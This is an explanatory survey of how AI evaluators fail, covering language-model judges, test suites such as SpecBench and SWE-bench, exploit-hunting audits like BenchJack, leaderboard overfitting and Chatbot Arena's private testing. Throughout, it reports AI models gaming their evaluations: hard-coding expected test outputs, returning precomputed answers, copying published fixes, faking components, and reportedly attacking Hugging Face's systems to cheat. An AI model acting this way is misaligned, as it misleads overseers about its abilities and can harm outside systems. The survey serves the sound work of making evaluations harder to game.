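Both defenses need a task with one right answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that a reference raised a judge's balanced accuracy on factual questions, the average of its success rates on right and wrong answers, from 0.645 without any help to 0.919. On summaries, a reference seemed to make the judge flag correct sentences as wrong, presumably because a good summary can leave out what another includes. That harm was statistically significant under only one of the paper's two scoring methods.

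A rubric is the usual alternative for such tasks, but a better judge can't make up for what the rubric omits. Even when Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with the stronger judge, judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model covered more of the listed points, but its answers were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most of the criteria rewarded including something, so longer answers with more claims scored well.

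Another approach is to show the judge an opposing argument. Kenton and colleagues had their model write a solution and then act as its critic. The judge read the critique before deciding, and the critic's reward rose when the solution's fell. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent instead of 72.6. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 percent. The steadier accuracy matters more than the higher peak, because a developer without true answers can't tell when to stop training.

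In early trials, however, the critic learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. Its critiques grew longer, and it won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which sometimes left the critic too little space to explain a real error.

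## Test suites and benchmark programs as evaluators

Running a program seems a much safer way to grade it than asking a language model, because polished wording can't get a wrong program past a test. But a test suite without the right inputs can miss a mistake, as the visible tests missed the interval-merging bug in Gozel's experiment. Even with better inputs, the program under test may be able to change the result the evaluator records.

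### Tests that cover too little

Suppose a specification requires a function that determines whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except that years divisible by 100 count only if they are also divisible by 400. The developer writes five tests, three visible and two hidden. The last two columns of the table show the answers from two attempts, one that checks only whether the year is divisible by 4 and one that checks whether it is on a list of two years.

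| Year | Test | Correct answer | `year % 4 == 0` | `year in (2000, 2024)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Visible | Leap | Leap | Leap |
| 2023 | Visible | Not leap | Not leap | Not leap |
| 2024 | Visible | Leap | Leap | Leap |
| 1900 | Held-out | Not leap | Leap (wrong) | Not leap |
| 2028 | Held-out | Leap | Leap | Not leap (wrong) |

Both functions pass every visible test and half of the held-out ones, a gap of 50 percentage points. The divisibility check is a common beginner's mistake, while the list is a copy of the answers. The gap shows that the visible tests overrated both functions, but it doesn't distinguish the mistake from the copying.

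In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured the same gap on 30 much larger tasks. The reference programs ranged from about 1,500 lines of code for a parser for the JSON data format to about 110,000 lines for an operating-system kernel. AI agents received a written specification and an average of 59 visible tests, and could keep revising their programs. Each visible test checks one feature, while the held-out tests combine features in ways the specification requires, for example by joining two database tables and grouping the rows in a single query.

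The agents usually passed nearly all the visible tests, but many of their programs did much worse on the held-out ones. With Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the average gap was 43 to 48 points. The worst gaps grew with the size of the task, with the 90th percentile rising by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program (the paper's abstract gives 28).

The fit is weak, with an R² of 0.21, so program length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues call length a coarse measure because some short programs have features that interact in difficult ways and some long ones divide easily into parts. Only eight of the tasks were longer than 25,000 lines, so a few unusually hard ones could also have affected the slope.

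In the most blatant case, an agent that was supposed to write a C compiler stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table. This program passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the held-out ones. The search procedure selected the table over the real compiler because the table had the higher visible score.

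Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent had written features that worked separately but not together, as in a database program that passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the held-out ones. The researchers call the whole gap between visible and held-out results "reward hacking", the usual term for gaming in AI research. But a mediocre programmer working honestly would also do worse on the held-out tests, which may be why more capable models had smaller gaps. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) distinguishes gaming from honest mistakes by counting reward hacking as only one kind of undeserved pass.

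When the agents could also see tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the compiler task grew by 25 points. Since the held-out tests are finite too, a small gap doesn't prove that a program is correct.

### Tests that reject correct programs

A test suite can also check for things that aren't in the specification. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent, mostly tests that required a particular implementation or checked for behavior missing from the task description. One task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't in the description, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails.

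The 59.4 percent applies only to tasks that o3 found hard. It comes to 82 tasks, or about 16 percent of the benchmark's 500, and the tasks OpenAI didn't audit may include more.

Overly strict tests score an honest programmer too low, but they favor a model that saw the original fix in its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's later release notes. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) asked models about the tasks before showing them any code. For every model, more than 65 percent of the tasks showed clear signs of leaked data, and for more than 18 percent the model recalled parts of the actual fix or the tests.

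In February 2026 OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. It withdrew that recommendation in July, after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of those tasks are broken. An AI-assisted review found that tests that let incomplete work pass were the main problem in 4.1 percent of the tasks, while human engineers put the figure at 9.4 percent.

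By then the best pass rate was 80.3 percent. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that passed only sound tasks could score at most 70 percent, so the best model must have passed some broken tasks, equal to at least a tenth of the total. Some of those passes may be incomplete fixes or lucky guesses, and others may come from models that had access to the original fix.

### Programs that can change their own results

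Many benchmarks run their tests in the environment where the agent has just worked, or rely on a report that the agent's code could have altered. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, 2026) reviews known incidents and sorts the underlying flaws into eight classes.

| Flaw | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent and the evaluator share an environment, so the agent's changes can affect the scoring |
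| Exposed answers | The agent can reach the reference solution |
| Running untrusted input | The evaluator executes material that the agent supplied |
| Injection into a judge | Text in the agent's output changes how a language-model judge understands its task |
| Weak matching | The scorer accepts answers that merely contain the right words |
| Gaps in scoring logic | The scorer checks something easier than the task |
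| Trusting untrusted output | The evaluator relies on a result that the agent could have changed |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has access it doesn't need, such as administrator rights |

Two of these weaknesses also occur in other evaluators. Weak matching let Edgenuity students pass by submitting lists of keywords, and injection let the same reply to every prompt win on AlpacaEval.

Wang and colleagues then built BenchJack, an AI agent that audits benchmarks. It works out how a benchmark scores models, looks for the eight kinds of flaw, and writes a program meant to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks. The program must run through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model under evaluation. BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and tests of web browsing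 and desktop computing. On nine of the ten, its programs got near-perfect scores without solving any tasks.

The total of 219 is less informative than it seems, because most flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. A flaw that affects every task can make the whole benchmark worthless, while dozens that affect one task each may barely change the score.

The researchers also had a coding agent repair the benchmarks. The original exploits then almost always failed, but BenchJack found new ones when it searched again. The repairs cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks. Where the agent and the evaluator shared an environment, code changes could not separate them, so the benchmark had to be redesigned.

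The researchers repeated the cycle of attack and repair up to three times on the four benchmarks that had responded well. The share of exploitable tasks fell from nearly 100 percent to below 10 percent, and to zero on the web-browsing and desktop benchmarks, WebArena and OSWorld. BenchJack could no longer find an exploit on those two, but a stronger agent might. A repair can also make a test reject legitimate solutions. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) addresses both concerns in a similar repair loop, by checking that legitimate solutions remain possible and by testing the repaired evaluator against stronger agents that played no part in the repairs.

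The models ranked on an exploitable benchmark have not necessarily exploited it. BenchJack had instructions to get a high score without doing the tasks, whereas the ranked models had instructions to do them. The audit shows how wrong a score could be, which is a good reason to fix a benchmark, but it doesn't show how wrong the published scores are.

Wang and colleagues argue that models already exploit benchmarks widely, but overstate some of their evidence. They say OpenAI's first audit found tests that incorrect solutions could pass, but it mostly found tests that correct solutions failed. They also write that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw two models cheat in more than 30 percent of runs, though METR's own account is more mixed.

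### What models do without being told to cheat

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that an early version of o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, a varied set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it cheated in about 30 percent of runs, including every run of one task. METR suggests that the model may have cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function, or because the tasks were harder.

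In one run, o3 was supposed to write a fast program for a calculation. Its program instead found and returned the answer the scoring system had already computed. METR asked the model ten times whether this plan followed the user's intentions, and all ten answers were "no".

Instructions against cheating made little difference. On one task, o3 planned to cheat in 80 percent of runs, both with the original prompt and when "Please do not cheat" was added, according to METR figures that Rogero (2026) reprints in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*. The share was 95 percent when the prompt asked for only the methods the task's designer had probably intended. METR ran each version only 20 times, so the higher figure may be due to chance.

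People who attempted METR's tasks could earn money for high scores, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. The comparison is somewhat unfair because people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few did.

A year later, cheating made one of METR's main measurements almost unusable. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains that the model's estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR (2026) says it detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

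In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports attempts to cheat, successful or not, by every model it examined on its cybersecurity tests. It had not prompted any of them to cheat. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing scores and believes that no successful cheating has inflated those scores. Asking the models about their cheating didn't work well, since they described it as wrong less than half the time.

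Some attempts to game a test involve systems outside it. Rogero recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests.

Models exploit evaluators without being prompted to, in anywhere from under 1 percent of runs to all of them, depending on the model and the task. The cheating rate on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another. Measuring how much a particular score depends on an exploit requires blocking the exploit and rerunning the benchmark.

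### Looking up the answer

Benchmarks built from old software bugs are vulnerable because the fixes have already been published. IQuestLab reported that its coding model, IQuest-Coder-V1, scored 81.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified. According to aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, the test environment was outdated and included the software's later history, where the model could read the fixes. In the official environment, the model scored 76.2 percent. Wang and colleagues say the model copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers.

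The flaw can also affect training. During a training run at the AI company Poolside, the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped by 20 percent one weekend, to about 64 percent, which would have put a fairly small model at the top of the leaderboard. Adams, Patankar and Martin write in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that they suspected an exploit because no other benchmark showed the same jump. The model had been finding the solutions in the software's history. Blocking that route uncovered further exploits.

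The best-known measurement comes from Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, published in June 2026 by Cursor, a company that sells AI coding tools. An AI auditor read 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 Max and judged that 63 percent of the successful ones had retrieved the known fix, usually from the public web. Cursor then removed the software's version history, blocked nearly all internet access, and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7 to 54.0 percent. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

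Cursor competes with some of the companies whose models it tested, and Jain recommends private benchmarks such as Cursor's own CursorBench, so the company benefits if people lose confidence in public ones. But Cursor reported that its own model had the largest drop, which makes the result more believable. Blocking the web also removes documentation that a programmer may legitimately consult, so some of the drop could come from losing that help. The figures are also harder to interpret because models tried to cheat more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

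*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a newer study with a more direct count, reports that a leading model copied published solutions word for word on 351 of the tasks it passed. With access to the code-hosting site GitHub blocked, the model still passed 237 of those tasks. The table compares the three cases. Its first two rows are rough estimates that assume blocking access affected only the copied passes.

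| Model | Score from copied fixes (points) | Score lost without access (points) | Share of copied passes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQuest-Coder-V1 | about 20 | 5.2 | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | about 55 | 14.1 | 26% |
| Leading model in the V2 study | 48 | 15.6 | 32% |

In all three cases, the model could apparently solve roughly 70 percent of the tasks without the answer it had copied, so the share of copied passes greatly overstates how much copying raised the score. ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 read the fix in more than 12 percent of the SWE-Bench Pro runs that another company, Datacurve, reviewed, yet its score barely changed in Cursor's test. This would make sense if Opus 4.6 could also have solved most of those tasks without the fix.

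Even so, the inflation is large enough to change rankings. On a related benchmark covering several programming languages, Composer 2.5 was 2.8 points ahead of Opus 4.6 with open access and 4.5 points behind without it. In a test by the software company Superconductor, the top-ranked agent fell to eighth place once it could no longer find solutions in the software's history.

Studies disagree about whether more capable models game tests more. Cursor saw larger drops in newer Claude models, SpecBench found smaller gaps in more capable ones, and AISI saw no clear trend. The Cursor and SpecBench results can both be true, because Cursor measured the benefit of finding an answer online, which takes some skill, while most of SpecBench's gap came from poorly built programs, which better models write less often.

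### A repaired benchmark

SWE-Bench Pro V2 is also an attempt to fix the benchmark. Dan and colleagues, most of whom work at Scale AI, repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. When an engineer rewrote a task description to correct a flaw, a second engineer who had never seen the original had to solve the task from the new text alone. During the test, an agent can connect only to the model that runs it.

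With internet access, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 5 percent of its runs on the repaired tasks, far less often than Opus 4.8 Max looked up fixes in Cursor's study. The models, prompts and tasks all differed, so the reason isn't clear. Without internet access, a few agents that couldn't download a software component made a fake one. Their programs passed the tests in the environment where the agents had worked, but failed when the evaluator copied only the submitted changes into a fresh environment and ran the tests there, because those changes didn't include the fake components.

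Under these stricter conditions, Opus 5 solved 99.4 percent of the tasks, and the weakest of the 11 systems solved 87.2 percent. The best models evidently don't need to look up the fixes during the test to score well. However, the fixes were public before these models were trained, and blocking internet access doesn't remove what a model has already memorized. The 99.4 percent therefore doesn't show how well Opus 5 would do on bugs that nobody has fixed yet.

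## Repeated submissions to leaderboards and fixed test sets

A scorer that never makes a mistake can still produce a misleading score. Suppose a competition has 10,000 photographs with secret yes-or-no labels, and a program tells each contestant exactly what share of their answers match. Each score reveals a little about the labels, so a contestant who submits often enough can combine this information to do well on these photographs without getting any better at judging new ones. This is adaptive overfitting, which means using earlier scores to choose submissions that fit the accidents of one fixed test set.

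### Climbing a leaderboard with coin flips

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a way to do this without looking at the photographs. The contestant answers every question by flipping a coin, submits the list, notes its score, and repeats this many times. The final submission uses the majority answer to each question among the lists that scored above half. The calculation below uses a slightly stronger version. It also includes the lists that scored under half, with all their answers reversed, so a list that was 49.6 percent right becomes 50.4 percent right.

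On 10,000 questions, a random list's score has a standard deviation of half a percentage point and differs from 50 percent by 0.4 points on average. After the reversals, each list therefore has about a 50.4 percent chance of being right on any question, and a majority vote of 1,000 such lists is right about 60 percent of the time.

More generally, take *k* lists and *n* questions. For one question, count +1 for each list that is right and −1 for each that is wrong. The total averages *k*√(2/π*n*), with a standard deviation of about √*k*. The vote is right when the total is positive, so

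$$P(\text{vote is right})\approx\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right)\approx\frac12+\frac1\pi\sqrt{\frac kn}$$

Here Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*, and the second approximation holds when *k* is much smaller than *n*. The lists' combined lean toward the right answer grows in proportion to *k*, but the random variation grows only with √*k*, so the gain also grows with √*k* and doubles with four times as many submissions. It halves if the test has four times as many questions.

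| Submissions | Best single random list | Majority vote | Majority vote on new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.8% | 51.0% | 50% |
| 100 | 51.3% | 53.2% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 78.8% | 50% |

The second column shows ordinary best-of-N selection, where the gain soon flattens out. The vote does much better because it uses all the scores instead of only the highest.

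Rounding the scores does little to prevent this attack. Blum and Hardt prove that the gain still grows with √(*k*/*n*) even if the reported scores are off by up to 1/√*n*, which is one percentage point in this example. Kaggle, the largest host of such competitions, rounded scores to about five decimal places, which is far too fine to stop the attack. A more obvious attack changes one answer at a time and checks whether the score rises. Coarse rounding would stop it, and because it identifies only one label per submission, 1,000 submissions would bring the score to only 55 percent.

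Researchers can make the same mistake by accident. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated a researcher with 10,000 training examples and another 10,000 in a holdout set for checking results. Each example had 10,000 random measurements and a random label, so no classifier could really be more than 50 percent accurate. The researcher looked for measurements that correlated with the label in the training data and kept those that showed the same correlation in the holdout set. A classifier that took a vote of the 500 strongest scored over 63 percent on the holdout set. Checking each measurement against the holdout set had the same effect as selecting random lists by their leaderboard scores, even though it looks like good practice.

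### Reporting only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, withholds most of this information. The leaderboard shows a contestant's new score only if it beats their previous best by a set margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise, it repeats the old score. With a margin of one point and a best score of 70, a submission that scores 70.6 leaves the leaderboard at 70, while one that scores 71.4 moves it to 71.

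This deprives the coin-flip attack of most of the information it needs. The first random list gets a score of about 50. To change that score, a later list has to score above 51, which is two standard deviations above average, and about one list in 44 does. To change it again, a list has to score above 52, and only about one in 30,000 does. After 1,000 submissions the contestant typically has two informative scores, and so has almost nothing to combine in a vote.

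The guarantee also covers cleverer attacks. Since every change raises the displayed score by at least the margin, a one-point margin allows at most about 100 changes, however many submissions a contestant makes. One can describe the whole exchange by listing when the score changed and what it changed to, so there are relatively few possible exchanges. Each determines what the contestant submits next. Blum and Hardt can therefore apply the standard statistics for submissions chosen in advance to every submission that could ever occur. With a suitable margin, the error in the best score is at most on the order of

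$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

After *k* submissions to a test set of *n* examples, an ordinary leaderboard's error can be on the order of √(*k*/*n*). No method can guarantee an error below the order of √((log *k*)/*n*), even if the contestant chooses all the submissions in advance.

The Ladder's guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. For 10,000 labels, 1,000 submissions and the most favorable margin, the theorem ensures with 95 percent confidence only that the error is below about 16 points, which is more than the coin-flip attack gains on an unprotected leaderboard. But a million submissions raise the bound only to about 19 points, while the coin-flip vote would match nearly every label on an unprotected leaderboard. In Blum and Hardt's simulations, the Ladder's error was far below its bound and no larger than one would expect from the random list that scored best by chance.

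Choosing a margin in advance is difficult, so they also designed a version that sets it from the data, using the question-by-question differences between the new submission and the previous best. They tried this version on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest about photo quality. The ranking hardly changed, with a few swaps in the top ten that were not statistically significant. There was little overfitting in that contest, so the result shows that the Ladder does little harm to a ranking that is already accurate, but it doesn't test how well the Ladder protects against overfitting.

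The Ladder has several weak points. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), which covers yes-or-no competitions, finds that if a contestant has many accounts, the number of labels needed for the same accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a vulnerability that causes severe overfitting when the test set is small.

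*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) raises a more recent objection, about benchmarks with several scores. It considers a leaderboard that has to track the best submission under every possible weighting of its criteria. If the number of criteria is fixed, the required test-set size grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. But the required size also grows exponentially with the number of criteria, and as criteria are added, it soon has to grow with the square root of the number of submissions. Many language-model benchmarks report a separate score for each task, so they may lack the protection that a single score would give.

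### Adding noise to the answers

Thresholdout, the reusable holdout from Dwork and colleagues, lets a researcher explore a training set freely and check many findings on a second, hidden set while limiting overfitting to the hidden set. For each finding, the program compares the results on the two sets. If they differ by less than a threshold, it returns the training result, which the researcher already knew. Otherwise, it returns the hidden set's result with a small random number added.

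With a threshold of four points, if a classifier is 71 percent accurate on the training set and 70 percent on the hidden set, the program reports 71 percent, and the researcher learns only that the two results are close. If a classifier is 63 percent accurate on the training set and 50 percent on the hidden set, the program reports a figure near 50 percent, which exposes the overfitting. The program also adds noise to the threshold so that a researcher can't find the exact hidden result by testing slightly different classifiers until the answer changes.

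The noise works because it limits how much any single example in the hidden set can change the probability of any answer. Computer scientists developed this property, called differential privacy, to protect people's records in databases. Here it prevents the researcher from learning much about the quirks of the particular sample. Findings based on the answers therefore hold for new data almost as well as if the researcher had never consulted the hidden set.

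Each answer that reveals a large difference uses up part of a budget, and the program stops answering when the budget runs out. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as the number of times the researcher overfits grows more slowly than the square of that size. A researcher who keeps submitting overfitted classifiers will therefore soon need a new hidden set.

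In the simulation with random measurements, Thresholdout prevented the researcher from overfitting to the hidden set and reported the accuracy correctly to within its four-point threshold. When 20 of the 10,000 measurements carried some information about the label, the researcher still found a good classifier. But the threshold and noise were smaller than the proof requires, so the guarantee doesn't formally cover these results.

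### New tests for old benchmarks

In 2019 two large studies looked for adaptive overfitting in practice and found very little. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images that researchers had used to compare models for almost a decade. They took new images from the same sources, followed the original labelling procedures as closely as they could, and retested models from across that period.

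| Benchmark and model | Original accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: best model | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10: ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10: random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 |
| ImageNet: PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |

Every model did worse on the new images, but the newest models lost the least accuracy. If years of tuning on the old test sets had caused the drops, the newest models should have lost the most, because their designers had the most earlier results to learn from. Each extra point of accuracy on the original test set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. The models' ranking also stayed almost the same.

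Recht and colleagues think the new images were harder. To test this, they paid workers to pick out the images that showed a given object. Models scored about 2 points higher than on the original ImageNet test when the new test used only the images workers picked most often, and about 12 points lower when it used images picked as often as the original ones. This seemingly minor choice changed scores by about 14 points. The study can't rule out that reuse raised every model's score by the same amount, but that would not change the ranking.

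A second study avoids this uncertainty about the difficulty of new images. Kaggle divides each competition's test set, usually at random, into a public part, which determines the scores that contestants see, and a private part, which determines the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared the two scores across 120 competitions. In the 34 that scored entries by plain accuracy, the average difference was usually within 2 percentage points and favored the public and private parts about equally often. The five competitions with larger gaps had very small test sets or other flaws, such as a non-random split.

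One competition studied by Roelofs and colleagues received 35,247 submissions and had about 249,000 public test examples. On yes-or-no questions, combining that many coin-flip submissions by vote would raise the public score by about 12 points, but the competition's public and private scores agreed closely, even among the top tenth of entries. In another large competition, the top entries' public scores were about a point too high. Differences between public and private scores that were too large to be chance were also more common among top entries than among teams' first attempts, which suggests there was probably some mild overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test examples.

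These contestants had a reason not to exploit the public score, since only the private score counted toward the prize. A company that advertises its result on a public benchmark doesn't have that reason. ImageNet is better evidence on this point, because researchers gained prestige from their scores on the reused test itself. But they were trying to build better models, not to raise their scores by any available means.

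Contestants who deliberately tune their entries to a leaderboard can raise their rank on it. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest on Higgs boson data in which one team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public leaderboard score. The team finished first in the public ranking but eighth in the private one. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) cites a recent study in which a model deliberately tuned on the test data reached the top ranks of a set of drug-research leaderboards. It also notes that nobody had isolated the effect of tuning every model in a comparison this way, which might inflate all the scores without changing the order.

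### Why reuse did so little harm

Researchers have proposed several explanations, and more than one may be right. Blum and Hardt suggest that people follow something like the Ladder without meaning to. If a research group ignores small changes and builds only on results that clearly beat the previous best, most scores don't influence its next model.

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) argue in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that reusing a test set does less harm when the models tested are similar. They compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85 percent of images on average, compared with 62 percent if their errors had been independent. A group of similar models is less likely than a varied group to include one that scores well by luck. The researchers calculate that this similarity lets ImageNet reliably test four times as many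 models, if the models are chosen in advance. The coin-flip attack is the opposite case, because its lists of guesses are random and match each other only by chance.

*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) shows that an attacker with no prior knowledge gains less from repeated submissions when each question has more possible answers. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so a random guess is almost always wrong, and the attacker learns little about the labels from its score. But an attacker who already has a good model can narrow each question to a few likely answers, which weakens this protection.

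*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) uses compression to explain how AI agents that do machine-learning research can avoid overfitting to a test set. A description that is short but sufficient to reproduce a model can contain few accidental details of the test set. This is similar to the argument for the Ladder, where a short record of the exchange limits the number of possible submissions.

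### Language-model benchmarks

These explanations only partly apply to today's language-model benchmarks. Coin flipping is useless on SWE-bench, because random text won't fix a bug, but it would work on yes-or-no questions and, less well, on multiple choice. Language models tend to make the same mistakes, as Kohli's nine judges did, so Mania and colleagues' argument probably still applies. The habit of acting only on clear improvements is less dependable, because an automated search can use every small change in a score, and benchmarks with many tasks report many scores at once.

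Small test sets are a greater concern. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks and AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, far fewer than the 10,000 examples that Roelofs and colleagues suggest. On a 500-task test, the score of a model that solves 80 percent of tasks has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If a developer tried ten equally good versions with independent errors, the best would score about 2.8 points above its true level. Real versions of a model mostly fail on the same tasks, so the gain should be smaller, but even one point can change a model's rank on a crowded leaderboard.

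The 2019 studies also measured a narrower problem than the one these benchmarks have. Kaggle kept its labels secret, so contestants could learn about them mainly through their scores. But a language model that saw a benchmark's solutions in training, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, can gain an advantage before its first submission, and the reassuring Kaggle results don't measure that effect.

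### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has no fixed test set. Visitors ask their own questions, so there are no hidden labels for a developer to infer. But a developer can still test many models and publish only the best.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined records of two million of these comparisons and sampled the site between January and March 2025 to look for unreleased models. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta in the period before it released Llama 4, and ten to Google. Adding Arena's separate leaderboard for image tasks raised Meta's total to 43. They found no private models from academic labs. The abstract of the paper's conference version also gives the figure of 27 but attributes the variants only to "one provider".

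Singh and colleagues simulated how much a developer could gain by publishing only the best of many variants, but their paper gives inconsistent results. In a summary, testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points, while in the main text, testing 20 raises it by about 50. On Arena's scale, a 50-point lead means winning about 57 percent of comparisons, and a 100-point lead about 64 percent.

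They also ran two small tests on the site itself. They submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, under two names, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked in between. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The first test shows that luck alone can move a model several places in the ranking. The gap in the second could come from luck, quality or both, because the margins of error were around 20 points or more in each direction.

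Most of the researchers work for Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say their experience submitting models prompted the study.

### Arena's reply

Arena published a list of what it considered factual errors:

| Claim | Arena's reply |
|---|---|
| Private testing can add 100 points | That number comes from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores. The real gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it disappears as new votes arrive |
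| Identical models got substantially different scores | Their confidence intervals overlap |
| Large companies get preferential treatment | Any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows, and Arena had tested nine for Cohere since January |
| The policy on private testing was unstated | Arena published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 |
| Open-source models have a share of only 8.8 percent | Including all models with downloadable weights, it is 40.9 percent |
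| Training on Arena data can improve performance by 112 percent | The researchers measured this on Arena-Hard, which has 500 fixed questions and a language-model judge |

Arena is right about the simulation, because the gain depends on how much the variants' scores differ, which the researchers had to assume. Arena's own figure is also plausible. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good variants should score about 14 points too high by chance. With such wide margins of error, the 17-point difference in Singh and colleagues' experiment with identical models is also unremarkable. But Singh and colleagues' objection still holds when the intervals overlap, because a developer who may publish the higher of two scores benefits from chance differences even if they aren't statistically significant.

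The dispute over open models is mostly about what counts as open. Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models, with 8.9 percent of the data, separately from models that only have downloadable weights, with 29.7 percent. The two groups total 38.6 percent, close to Arena's figure.

Both sides may be right about access, because a rule can allow everyone to test many variants while only a few companies know about it or have the variants to test. Arena promised to "explicitly state" in a future policy that all developers may test multiple variants, which suggests that the earlier policy was unclear on this.

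Arena's main defense is that new votes remove the selection bias. New votes do reduce the part of the bias that comes from luck. If a variant's score is 14 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 votes at its true level bring the combined error down to about 7. They don't reduce the advantage of a variant that wins because voters like its manner, since the new voters will probably like it too. Arena regards that as a benefit, and said in a statement quoted by The Decoder that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing." Whether this is a benefit depends on what the score is meant to measure. Popularity with Arena's voters is a reasonable thing to measure, but many readers take the ranking as a guide to which model is most capable.

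The ranking could also mislead if the model on the leaderboard was not the one released to the public, as happened with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. In a statement reprinted by the programmer Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the listed version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena released more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons for public review and said it would add the public version. More votes for the customized model could not have corrected the problem, because they would have measured a model that the public couldn't use.

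LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, updated in May 2025, addresses some of the criticism. Under the policy, all developers may test multiple variants, and only publicly available models can appear on the leaderboard. If a developer tests more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena marks the released model's score as provisional until the model has 2,000 new votes. LMArena also promises to publish a list of retired models and all the votes behind the leaderboard.

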